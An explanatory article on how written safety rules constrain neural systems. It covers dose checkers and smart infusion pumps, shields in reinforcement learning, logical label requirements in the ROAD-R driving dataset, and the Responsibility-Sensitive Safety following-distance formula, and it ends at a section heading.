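# Explicit safety rules for neural systems in driving, healthcare and criminal justice

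## How a written rule can limit a neural network

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its designers choose its structure and training data, and a training procedure then adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match the examples well enough. No line of the finished program contains a speed limit, a maximum dose or a rule of evidence, so nobody can confirm by inspecting the program that it will follow one. A common remedy is to write the rule separately and make the system, or the people who use it, comply. This approach suits driving, healthcare and criminal justice because a single bad output can injure someone or deprive them of their liberty, and because all three fields had written rules long before they had neural networks.

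### One dose and one maximum

Suppose a hospital uses a network to propose a painkiller's infusion rate in milligrams per hour, based on the age, weight, laboratory values and pain scores in the patient's record. The hospital's pharmacists have written a rule that no patient receives more than 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight per hour. For a patient whose recorded weight is 60 kg, the maximum is 6 mg per hour. If the network proposes 8 mg per hour, a small separate program compares that rate with the maximum and sends 6 mg per hour to the pump.

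The whole arrangement is a *neural system*, a system whose output comes wholly or partly from a trained neural network. The pharmacists' maximum is an *explicit constraint*, a written rule that limits which outputs the system may give and that a machine or a person can check. The small program is a *checker*, a separate component that tests each proposed output and passes, changes or blocks it. The weight of 60 kg is part of the *estimated state*, the system's estimate of the world based on sensors or records. The checker reads this weight from the patient's record without weighing the patient.

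The constraint is *hard* if the checker acts on every output, so that no rate above the maximum can leave the system. It is *soft* if the hospital only penalised high doses during training, or shows a warning that a nurse can dismiss, because violations become rarer but stay possible. A real hospital has many such rules, including daily totals and lower maxima for patients with failing kidneys, and some of them conflict. The *specification* is the full set of rules, with their parameters and order of priority. Cutting 8 to 6 is not always right, since a patient who seems to need 8 may need a different drug. In doubtful cases like this, the checker can make a *hand-off*, passing the decision to a doctor.

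### Five places where the rule can act

The earliest point at which a rule can enter is the training objective. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the examples, and designers can add a penalty for breaking the rule:

loss(y) + λ · g(y)

Here g(y) grows with the size of the violation and λ sets how much the violation counts. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, tried a version of this on a simulated racing car. Their network learned steering from recorded drives and two rules requiring the car to turn back from whichever edge of the road it was near. Raising λ at first improved both steering accuracy and a danger score that added up the violations. Raising it too far made training worse, because the rules became too strict to fit alongside the data. This kind of penalty is soft,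 and it acts on a total over the training examples, whereas the pharmacists' maximum applies to each patient. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, point out that penalties generally cannot guarantee compliance once the network is in use, particularly on inputs unlike its training data.

Designers can instead build the rule into the network's last layer. In the standard form, which *Pinet* (2025) describes, the network produces a raw output and a final layer replaces it with the nearest point of the allowed set. For the painkiller, every number above 6 becomes 6. This is a hard constraint, but how strictly it holds depends on the shape of the rule. Where the limits are curved and interact, no simple formula finds the nearest allowed point, so Goertzen and colleagues search for it in steps, replacing the curved limits with straight-line approximations and moving a cautious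 distance each time. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the remaining violation shrinks by at least a constant factor with every step. A finite number of steps can therefore leave a small violation, and a designer who cannot accept any has to aim slightly inside the limit.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that adjusts the probabilities a network assigns to its options so that the system's choice obeys a rule, such as never recommending two medicines that are dangerous together. If three options have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the rule permits only the first, the layer averages the first two and puts the permitted one slightly ahead, which gives 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. The system then picks the permitted option. When several choices are linked, the layer settles them one at a time, after a preparatory computation that prevents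 an early choice from leaving a later one with no legal option. Of the six earlier methods that the paper compares, two guarantee compliance but do not scale to most of its tasks, and four scale but do not guarantee compliance. On a task of finding paths across 30 × 30 game maps, the approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, while the new layer always did.

In research on systems that learn by trial and reward, a checker placed outside the network is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two positions for it. Placed before the learner, the shield provides a list of safe actions to choose from; placed after the learner, it replaces a chosen action only when that action is unsafe. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea to older work on monitoring computer programs as they run, and stresses that a shield needs no access to the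 learned component's workings and interferes as little as possible. A hospital could therefore replace its dosing network and keep the checker. The shield imposes a hard constraint, but for a moving vehicle it has to look ahead, because a car can be breaking no rule now and already be too close to stop. That takes a model of how the world responds to each action, so *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes the enforced decisions as safe "within the assumed model".

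A rule can also be written into a large language model's instructions. An operator can put the hospital's dosing guideline before every question, and the network processes it like any other input text. A capable model may follow the guideline nearly always, but the constraint is soft because nothing blocks an answer that violates it, such as 8 mg per hour, from reaching the reader. Adding a checker can make the constraint hard, provided the checker extracts the right drug and dose from free prose.

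Finally, the rule can bind people instead of software. For example, it can require a second nurse to confirm every opioid infusion, or a detective to find independent evidence before an arrest. Such a rule is soft because it works only as far as people follow it, but software can help enforce it by refusing to continue until the second nurse logs in.

Hospital infusion pumps show how such limits work in daily use. A "smart" pump checks the rate a clinician enters against a drug library of preset limits. It need not contain a neural network, but its limits are explicit constraints like those in the painkiller example. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the protocol of a study of infusion errors, gives the usual distinction that a clinician can override a soft limit after confirming it but cannot override a hard one. Souza, Mourad and colleagues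 (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020 and found that clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. All the authors work for Baxter Healthcare, which makes infusion pumps, and the data come from a single pump platform.

### What the checker guarantees

The painkiller example has a general form. The network proposes an output from its input x:

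y = f(x)

The checker returns the nearest output that the rule allows:

y* = the z in C(s′) that minimises ‖z − y‖

The estimated state is s′, and C(s′) is the set of outputs that the rule allows in that state. If y is already in C(s′), the nearest allowed output is y itself, so the checker passes it unchanged. When s′ = 60 kg, C(s′) contains every rate from 0 to 6, and the checker changes a proposed rate of 8 to 6.

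Now suppose that the patient weighs 40 kg and somebody copied the recorded weight from another chart. For this true state s, C(s) runs only from 0 to 4. The checker still returns 6, which is in C(s′) as its designers proved it would be, and the patient receives one and a half times the written maximum. The proof ensures that the output is also in C(s) only when C(s′) lies wholly inside C(s), as it would if the record had understated the weight. The patient would then be protected from an overdose but might get too little pain relief.

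This gap can cancel most of a checker's benefit. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) simulates a vehicle that flees a pursuer and knows the pursuer's position only through noisy measurements. A safety filter takes over the steering in situations where a collision could become unavoidable. The paper computes this set of situations in different ways and runs each resulting filter 7,500 times at each level of starting uncertainty. The results at the lowest level were as follows.

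| Safety filter | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | – |
| Designed for exact positions, fed with estimates | 30.4% | 22.8% |
| The same, with the larger of two fixed safety margins | 7.2% | 85.5% |
| Designed for the estimate and its uncertainty | 2.5% | 100% |

A filter that is provably safe for exact positions prevented almost no collisions when it ran on estimates, because it intervened too late. Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the noise large and had the pursuer play its worst-case strategy, so the contrast between the rows matters more than the percentages. The successful filter enlarges the forbidden region as uncertainty grows and treats surprising measurements as if an opponent had chosen them. It guarantees a probability of about 98.9% of being outside the collision zone at any one instant, which is weaker than guaranteeing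 the same probability over a whole run. The guarantee also assumes that the estimator's reported uncertainty is correct.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) considers agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, which sometimes mistakes one state for another. Scarbro and Mangal define a shield for perfect perception, which assigns a set of allowed actions to each true state, and a shield for imperfect perception, which can use only the history of past actions and observations. To build the second, they estimate from labelled data how often the network confuses each state with another, and put a confidence interval around each error rate. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief about the state that is consistent with those intervals.

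In the worked example, an action is safe in only one of two possible states. After an observation, the probability of being in the safe state is between 0.538 and 0.871. If the required probability is 0.6, the shield blocks the action because the low end of the range is below 0.6. The guarantee is again conditional, because it holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated intervals. Designers therefore don't have to trust the estimated state, but they still have to trust the estimate of how often it is wrong. If a camera meets fog that was absent from the labelled data, its error rates may fall outside the intervals.

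### Three conditions

Write M(s) for the outputs that the authors of a rule meant to allow when the true state is s. For a hard constraint to deliver what its authors wanted, three things have to hold:

1. The wording matches the intention: C(s) lies inside M(s).
2. The estimated state is right, or wrong only in a harmless direction: C(s′) lies inside C(s).
3. Nothing bypasses the rule: the output that reaches the world is the one that came out of the checker.

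Together these put the delivered output inside M(s). If any of them fails, the patient can be harmed even if the checker works perfectly.

Even a single number can be hard to match to the intention behind a rule, because a limit set too high lets errors through and one set too low interrupts normal care. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers tested limits for a neonatal intensive care unit before putting them into use. They used the unit's reports of wrong infusion rates to derive typical mistakes (rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and rates swapped between drugs), then programmed pumps with 226 test cases for two imaginary babies of 1 kg and 3.5 kg. Even a well-chosen limit can miss most errors, because a maximum rate cannot catch a wrong rate that stays below it. *ECLIPSE* cites an earlier survey of one hospital in which Husch and colleagues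 found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong medicine. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

A rule works only when it is not bypassed, which is the easiest of the conditions to overlook. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of checkers, says that safety holds "as long as the shield is used". In the data of Souza and colleagues, about 4% of infusions ran in basic mode, outside the drug library and its limits, and at one extreme an institution used the library for only 73.2% of its infusions. Even at a hard limit, a clinician can leave the library instead of correcting the entry. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports basic mode for 11–16% of infusions. The researchers learned from the pumps' users that they bypassed the library because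 it lacked too many of the fluids the unit ordinarily gave.

### Violations, interventions and harm

Studies of rule-bound systems often report a *violation rate*, the share of outputs that break at least one constraint. To interpret this rate, readers need to know where in the system the researchers measured it. If the painkiller network proposes a rate above the maximum for 30 patients in 100, the violation rate is 30% before the checker and zero after it. Only the 30% figure describes the network, because the violation rate after the checker would be zero for any network.

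Neither number measures the rate of harm. Most of the 30 excessive proposals might have hurt nobody, because pharmacists set maximum doses with a safety margin. The 70 that passed may include one for a patient whose recorded weight was wrong, or one that was within the limit but still unsuitable for the patient.

An evaluation needs to count interventions separately from rule violations, because a shield that looks ahead acts before any rule is broken and can intervene far more often than violations would occur. In the pursuit simulation, the best filter took over in every run at the lowest level of starting uncertainty and in 91.3% of runs at the highest, although more than two thirds of the unfiltered runs ended without a collision. A passenger would notice such frequent interventions, and so would a hospital whose staff had to deal with each one.

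The pump records showed an average of 33.3 alerts for every 100 infusions that used the library, while clinicians changed the programming in about 3 of every 100. Souza and colleagues could not tell whether the original entries in those cases would have injured anyone, or whether the overrides were mistakes. Many alerts probably concerned deliberate, expected increases in dose. Their count of corrected entries also includes every hard-limit alert, although clinicians may have responded to some of those by leaving the library. An override rate above 90% is good evidence that the limits interrupt people too often, but weak evidence about whether they help or harm patient safety.

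### Rule traces and post-hoc explanations

A checker can log a *rule trace*, a record of which rule, applied to which facts, allowed or blocked an output. For the painkiller, the trace would list the maximum rate (0.1 mg/kg/h), the patient's weight from the record (60 kg), the proposed rate (8 mg/h) and the delivered rate (6 mg/h). The trace is exact because the program that wrote it also changed the rate. It also includes the estimated state, here the patient's weight, so a nurse who can see that the patient is far from 60 kg may catch the error.

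The trace does not explain why the network proposed 8. Developers usually look for that reason with a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a network's output that another method produces afterwards. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one case and report which inputs weighed most in it. The simpler model may not match how the output actually arose, a weakness that Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) call a fidelity gap in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*. An explanation that attributes the dose to a high pain score could therefore be plausible and reassuring but wrong. A trace avoids this problem because it accounts only for the limit.

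The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s followed rules that specialists had dictated, and MYCIN, an early medical one, could show its users which rules had led to a diagnosis. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, recounts that such systems proved brittle and hard to extend to messy data, and that from the 1990s the field moved to learned models that were often more accurate but much harder to inspect. Interest in explanation returned in the mid-2010s, helped by the European Union's data protection regulation and a research programme at the American defence agency DARPA, both from 2016. Much of the early work used post-hoc methods, which describe a network's output after it has been produced. Since 2020 research has shifted towards neurosymbolic AI, which combines trained networks with explicit logic so that rules shape or check the output. Of the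 273 studies in the review, 45% built such hybrids, 26% fed rules into training and 29% extracted rules from networks already trained. Few of the studies tested their explanations on people.

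## Logical requirements on a network that reads road scenes

In the painkiller example, the estimated state was one number in a patient's record. A self-driving car has to estimate its state from camera images and other sensor data, usually with neural networks, and that estimate can be impossible as well as wrong. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows a network that labelled a traffic light red and, one frame later, both red and green. A written rule can exclude the second reading, but it cannot determine which colour the light was.

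In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules of this kind for an existing set of driving videos and tested six networks against them. They then tried applying the rules in a soft way and a hard way, separately and together.

### Labels and requirements

The dataset has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box labels from a list of 41: 10 agents (such as pedestrian or bus), 19 actions (such as braking, waiting to cross or showing a red light) and 12 locations (such as a junction or the left pavement). A network has to find the boxes in new footage and label them. For each box, it gives every label a score between 0 and 1 and predicts the labels that score above a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

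Each requirement is a formula of propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "not", "and" and "or". The traffic-light rule becomes "not red, or not green". Of the 243 requirements, 214 have this form, which prevents two labels from applying together. Another 27 make one label depend on others. For example, anything labelled as crossing must also be labelled as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. A prediction is admissible if it satisfies all 243. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which 4,985,868 are admissible.

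These rules describe what a scene can contain, not how people should behave in it. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians do not always do so, and because expressing it would require a richer logic, such as one that separates what should happen from what does. As a hard constraint on labels, it would stop the network from reporting anyone who crosses elsewhere. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the street away from a crossing.

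The paper also drops every requirement that the annotators' labels contradicted even once. It dropped "Nothing can move both towards and away from the car" for this reason, although the labels were wrong. The filter ensures that the rules agree with the dataset, but they can still be wrong about real roads. One remaining requirement forbids cyclists from braking, and another forbids a traffic light from being red and amber at once, although British lights show both just before they turn green.

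### Why over 90% of predictions broke a requirement

The six networks shared one object detector and differed in how they combined information from successive frames. None used the requirements in training. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of their predictions violated at least one requirement, and at 0.9 the rate reached 99%. More accurate networks did not violate the requirements less often. RCGRU, which carries information from frame to frame in a recurrent memory, detected road events better than the simpler C2D but had more violations.

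The networks probably broke the requirements so often mostly because they gave boxes too few labels, rather than contradictory ones. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two requirements, since it has neither an agent nor a location. Most predictions broke roughly two, and the violation rate was highest at the strictest threshold, where the fewest labels survive. The paper does not give a count for each requirement, so this explanation is an inference.

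In the master's thesis *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, Packo (2024) retrained RCGRU and recounted the violations without the empty boxes. The violation rate followed a U-shaped curve, lowest at thresholds of about 0.3 to 0.4. Below that range, boxes collect labels that exclude one another, and above it they lose their agent or location label. All six original networks did label some traffic lights both red and green, but the 90% figure combines such contradictions with cases where the network's confidence was too low to assign an agent or location label.

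### Constrained loss

The soft method adds a penalty to the training loss, as in the general form λ · g(y) given earlier. Training works by small adjustments to scores, so each requirement first has to become a number that changes gradually. Fuzzy logic provides this by allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not red" becomes 1 minus the score for red, and a formula called a t-norm stands in for "and", from which a matching formula for "or" follows. The penalty is

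α · Σ (1 − t(r))

where t(r) is the degree to which requirement r is true, the sum runs over all 243 requirements, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a light scores 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. "Not red" is then true to degree 0.2 and "not green" to degree 0.4, and the three standard t-norms give different penalties for the same contradiction.

| T-norm | "a or b" becomes | Truth of "not red, or not green" | Penalty (α = 1) |
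|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the larger of a and b | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b, at most 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | a + b − ab | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The choice also affects what the network learns. Under Gödel, the penalty depends only on the lower score, green, so training pushes green down but not red. Under Łukasiewicz, training pushes both down equally.

This penalty did not significantly reduce violations in the original experiments, and Packo found no reduction either. One possible reason is that the Łukasiewicz formula adds up the label scores. If each of the ten agent labels scores 0.1, the total is 1 and the requirement for an agent counts as fully satisfied, even though the prediction contains no agent at a threshold of 0.5.

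The penalty can improve accuracy, which is usually measured by mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the annotated box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each label, average precision combines how many real cases the network finds with how many false alarms it raises. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all labels.

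In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023) found that the penalty helps most when labelled examples are scarce. With 20% of the labelled training data, the Gödel version raised RCGRU's score from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the data, the Gödel version lowered the score from 33.39 to 32.16, while the Łukasiewicz version raised it to 34.42. The penalty also works on unlabelled video, because checking a prediction for contradictions doesn't require knowing the right answer. With 10% of the data labelled and another 10% unlabelled, the product version scored 27.24, compared with 24.49 for a network trained without the penalty on the labelled part alone. Stoian and colleagues estimated that a standard implementation would need more than 100 GiB of graphics memory. Since most requirements mention only a few labels, they reduced this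 to less than 25 GiB by skipping the rest.

### Constrained output

The hard method uses a checker to correct each prediction after the network has made it. The checker assigns each label a penalty for being changed, then searches for the set of changes that satisfies all 243 requirements with the lowest total penalty. In the most successful version, the penalty is the network's average precision for that label multiplied by its confidence in the current decision. The confidence is the label's score if the network predicts the label is present, and 1 minus the score if it predicts the label is absent.

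Take a box around a traffic light, with invented scores, a threshold of 0.5 and all other labels absent.

| Label | Score | In the prediction? | Average precision | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | yes | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Green | 0.60 | yes | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Traffic light for the car's own lane | 0.45 | no | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Other traffic light | 0.20 | no | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The prediction "red, green" breaks five requirements. The two colours exclude each other, each colour needs a traffic light, and the box lacks both an agent and a location. Removing green and adding the light for the car's own lane repairs all five, because a traffic light needs no location. The penalty for these changes is 0.30 + 0.33 = 0.63. Removing red instead of green would raise the penalty to 0.81, and removing both colours would carry a penalty of 0.78 and still leave the box without an agent.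 The checker therefore outputs "traffic light for the car's own lane, red", raising the light's score to 0.501, just above the threshold, and lowering green's to 0.499, just below it.

No known algorithm quickly finds the repair with the lowest total penalty in every case, but a standard solver took on the order of a thousandth of a second at most. The choice of penalties matters more than the speed. When Giunchiglia and colleagues gave every label the same penalty, so that the checker changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell for all six networks. Weighting by average precision removed this loss.

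The results for RCGRU separate the contributions of the two methods. The penalty here is the Łukasiewicz version.

| Version of RCGRU | Predictions that break a requirement | Mean average precision, overlap 0.5 | Mean average precision, overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | at least 92% | 30.78 | 15.98 |
| Constrained loss | no significant reduction | 31.78 | 17.26 |
| Constrained output | none | 30.78 | 16.03 |
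| Both | none | 31.81 | 17.27 |

The loss produces nearly all the gain in accuracy, but only the checker provides the guarantee. Each accuracy figure is the best result across several settings, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

### Consistent and still wrong

The violation rate is zero, but the mean average precision is about 32 out of 100. This is possible because nearly five million label combinations satisfy the requirements, and most of them are false for any given box. If the light in the worked example was really green, the checker deleted the only correct colour and produced a reading that satisfied every requirement. A car that acts on that reading would have an estimated state that is consistent but wrong.

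Repairs can also introduce errors. In one of Packo's examples, the network gave a pedestrian on the left pavement only the label "moving away". The checker had to add an agent and a location, and chose "emergency vehicle" and "parking". It did so because the penalty for adding a label was lowest for the labels the network recognised worst, and the network's average precision was 0% for "emergency vehicle" and 0.03% for "parking". When Packo based the penalty on confidence alone, the checker chose "pedestrian" and "left pavement", which had the highest confidence scores among the missing agents and locations (0.48 and 0.25). He reports that penalties based on confidence consistently outperformed the original ones.

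### Building the guarantee into the network

The ROAD-R checker works from outside the network, but other designs build the network so that its outputs must satisfy the constraints. According to Giunchiglia and colleagues, MultiplexNet rewrites the constraints as a list of alternatives and gives the output layer a separate transformation for each. This method can handle numerical limits as well as labels, but the list can become very long when many rules interact.

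ConstraintNet takes the allowed region as an extra input and computes its output as a weighted average of the region's corners. If the region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, this average always stays inside it. The method suits a quantity like acceleration, whose limits change from moment to moment, better than it suits 41 yes-or-no labels. DeepSaDe enforces the rule during training, when a constraint solver chooses the last layer's weights so that the rule holds for every input in a stated range. This makes training slower, but the finished network's outputs need no correction.

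### From labels to driving decisions

NeurIPS's *ROAD-R 2023* (2023) was a competition based on the dataset. One task limited the labelled data, and another required predictions to satisfy the logical requirements. According to Packo, the winning teams used newer and larger models. One team used the YOLOv8 detector to find the agents and a separate video model to recognise their actions and locations, then lowered the scores of actions that broke a requirement.

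Work from 2025 and 2026 uses written rules in other ways. *RBT4DNN* (2025) generates test images from them. For example, if a requirement begins "if the car is in the rightmost lane", an image generator produces scenes of that kind, which developers can use to look for failures. *LSRE* (2025) deals with rules that are hard to put into logic, such as yielding to an emergency vehicle. It uses a large vision-language model, which handles images and text together, to supervise the training of a faster model that estimates the risk of a violation while the car drives. Because that estimate comes from a neural network, it has no guarantee like that of the ROAD-R checker.

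In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) apply rules to the driving commands themselves. Their network takes a camera image, the car's speed and other measurements, and a navigation instruction, and produces throttle and steering commands. It first learned to imitate about 20,000 examples from the CARLA driving simulator. In a second stage of training, it generated four actions for each scene. A rule evaluator projected the car's motion a short way ahead and scored each action +1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it broke. The reward was essentially the average of these scores minus a penalty for departing from the expert's action. The rules came from the British Highway Code and covered speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

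On about 3,600 held-out images, the best version raised the share of passed checks from 92.9% to 97.6%. Despite passing 92.9% of checks, the network trained only by imitation never began to slow down when it had to give way to a pedestrian. After the second stage, it began to slow down in every tested case. Compliance on speed on icy roads also rose from 43.6% to 100%, while following distance improved only slightly.

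A reward of this kind is a soft constraint. Dagda and colleagues used the same evaluator to compute the reward and score the test, and it relied on scene descriptions from another vision-language model, which may be wrong. They also ran the test offline, scoring short predicted trajectories from recorded scenes. In closed-loop driving, each command changes what the camera captures next, but in this test an early mistake could not lead the car into a situation missing from the recordings.

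## A formula for safe following distance: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In the Highway Code experiment by Dagda and colleagues, rewarding a network for obeying the rules improved its following distance only slightly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes following distance a hard constraint instead. Its formulas define the smallest safe gap between road users, and its instructions specify what a car must do when a gap becomes too small. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* for Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

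Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a model intended to show that a car drives safely without relying on test mileage. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer than that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. No car can be certain of avoiding accidents, because on a busy motorway the vehicles around it can box it in and hit it. The model therefore aims to guarantee only that a car following its rules will not cause an accident.

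### Five rules and two distances

The model starts from the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn it into five rules. A driver should not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver should also take care where the view is blocked, and avoid any accident they can without causing another. According to Mobileye's web page *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, the last rule takes priority over some traffic laws, so a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a crash.

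The model makes these rules checkable by defining a minimum distance along the lane and another across it. A situation is dangerous only when both gaps are below their minimums. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no gap along the lane, but they are safe as long as they keep enough room between their sides.

The required reaction, called the proper response, depends on which distance became too small last. If one car was behind the other and the gap shrank, the rear car brakes. If they were side by side and one drifted across, both must stop moving towards each other. At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. Even a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room.

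### Deriving the minimum gap

The formula for following distance describes a particular worst case. The front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car is accelerating at that moment and takes time to react, and then it brakes less sharply than the front car. The formula uses these symbols:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
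- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The minimum gap is the whole distance that the rear car travels before stopping, minus the distance that the front car travels:

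d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s before it starts braking. The front car stops within 56.3 m. The safe following distance then depends on b_min.

| b_min (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
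| 4 | 83 m | 2.8 |
| 6 | 42 m | 1.4 |
| Just under 8 | 21 m | 0.7 |

Many drivers learn to keep a two-second gap, which is 60 m at this speed. That gap satisfies the formula if b_min is above about 4.9 m/s² and violates it otherwise. Two engineers who accept the formula but choose different values of b_min could therefore disagree about whether an ordinary careful driver violates it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the parameters. A very high b_max would cover almost every front car, but the rear car would then have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary. They calculate that a car at 30 m/s with strong brakes would need a gap of about 45 m, and reject this as impractical because motorway drivers often keep much less. By that standard, the 42 m in the table is hardly more practical, and 83 m is far worse. The formula permits the gaps found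 in busy motorway traffic only if the rear car can brake almost as hard as the car in front. Researchers have since studied the parameters using recordings of human driving, including on German motorways. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which describes a motion planner based on an extended version of the model, cites several of these studies.

A crash may still be avoidable when the gap is below the minimum. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. That suits a safety guarantee, but it makes it harder to find situations where a car could physically avoid a crash but its software fails to. The method therefore replaces the RSS distances with a version based on physical limits.

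### Why the rear car does not hit the front car

The proof divides a journey into stretches that each begin and end in a safe situation. At the start, the rear car is stationary and safe. No collision can happen while the gap stays above the minimum. When the gap reaches the minimum, the rear car has just enough room to avoid hitting the front car in the worst case, provided it accelerates at no more than a during the response time and then brakes at b_min or harder. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it may not move off until the situation is safe. The same argument then applies to the next stretch.

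A car with several neighbours can check each one separately. Each check gives an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works because the model never requires a car to speed up. If it required a car to accelerate away from another approaching fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The proof for a single lane depends on several assumptions:

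- The front car never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backwards.
- The rear car can always brake by at least b_min, whatever the condition of its brakes and the road.
- It starts braking within the response time.
- It knows the gap and both speeds.
- The gap shrinks gradually, so the danger begins at the minimum distance. A car that cuts in from the next lane can create a much smaller gap at once, and the model treats that as a breach of the lateral rule by the car that cut in.

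Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. They conclude that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules, a result they call "utopia". In real traffic, where some people break the rules, the model guarantees only that a car following them is not responsible for a collision.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the single-lane proof with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The researchers then translated the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and ran it in simulation. Monitors derived from the model measured how closely the simulated cars matched it. Such a proof rules out mathematical mistakes, but it still depends on assumptions about brakes and other drivers.

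One of the original proof's assumptions is that b_min is smaller than b_max, so that the gap is smallest when both cars have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes. If b_min is 8 and b_max is only 3, with the other values as before, the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating for half a second while the front car slows down, which closes the gap by 0.75 m. It then closes another 0.9 m while braking, until its speed has fallen to that of the front car. If the cars start less than 1.65 m apart, they collide before either has stopped. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases.

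### The formula as a checker on a learned planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate the safety rules from the driving policy, which chooses the car's speed and position. The policy can be a neural network that learns from rewards for comfort, progress and following the route. It outputs an acceleration command, and the formula limits which commands may reach the car's controls. In the notation used earlier, y is the proposed acceleration, s′ contains the measured gaps and speeds, and C(s′) is the set of accelerations that the proper response allows. In a safe situation, this set does not restrict the policy. Once the gap has been too small for longer than the response time, the set contains only braking at b_min or harder.

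A shield for a moving vehicle must look ahead, and this checker does so because its minimum gap includes the distance needed to stop. Slides hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, present the model both as a check on a self-driving car's decisions and as a benchmark that regulators could apply to any manufacturer.

The response time runs from the sensor reading to the control command, so a change that slows any step in between can make a previously safe gap too short. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that send some of their computing to a nearby server. This saves energy and computing power on board, but wireless communication adds a delay. In the worked example with b_min = 6, raising the response time from 0.5 to 1 second increases the minimum gap from 42 m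 to 66 m.

Their system lets the car use the remote planner while the gap is safe for the longer, remote response time. If the gap becomes too small for that, the car checks whether it is still safe for the on-board response time plus the time needed to switch. If so, the car keeps using the remote planner but gets the on-board planner ready. If not, it switches back at once and performs the proper response. Dehler and colleagues compared this system with other offloading systems in simulation and ran it on a test car. They report that it improved safety but reduced the time during which the car could use the remote server.

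### Ice, slopes and sensor errors

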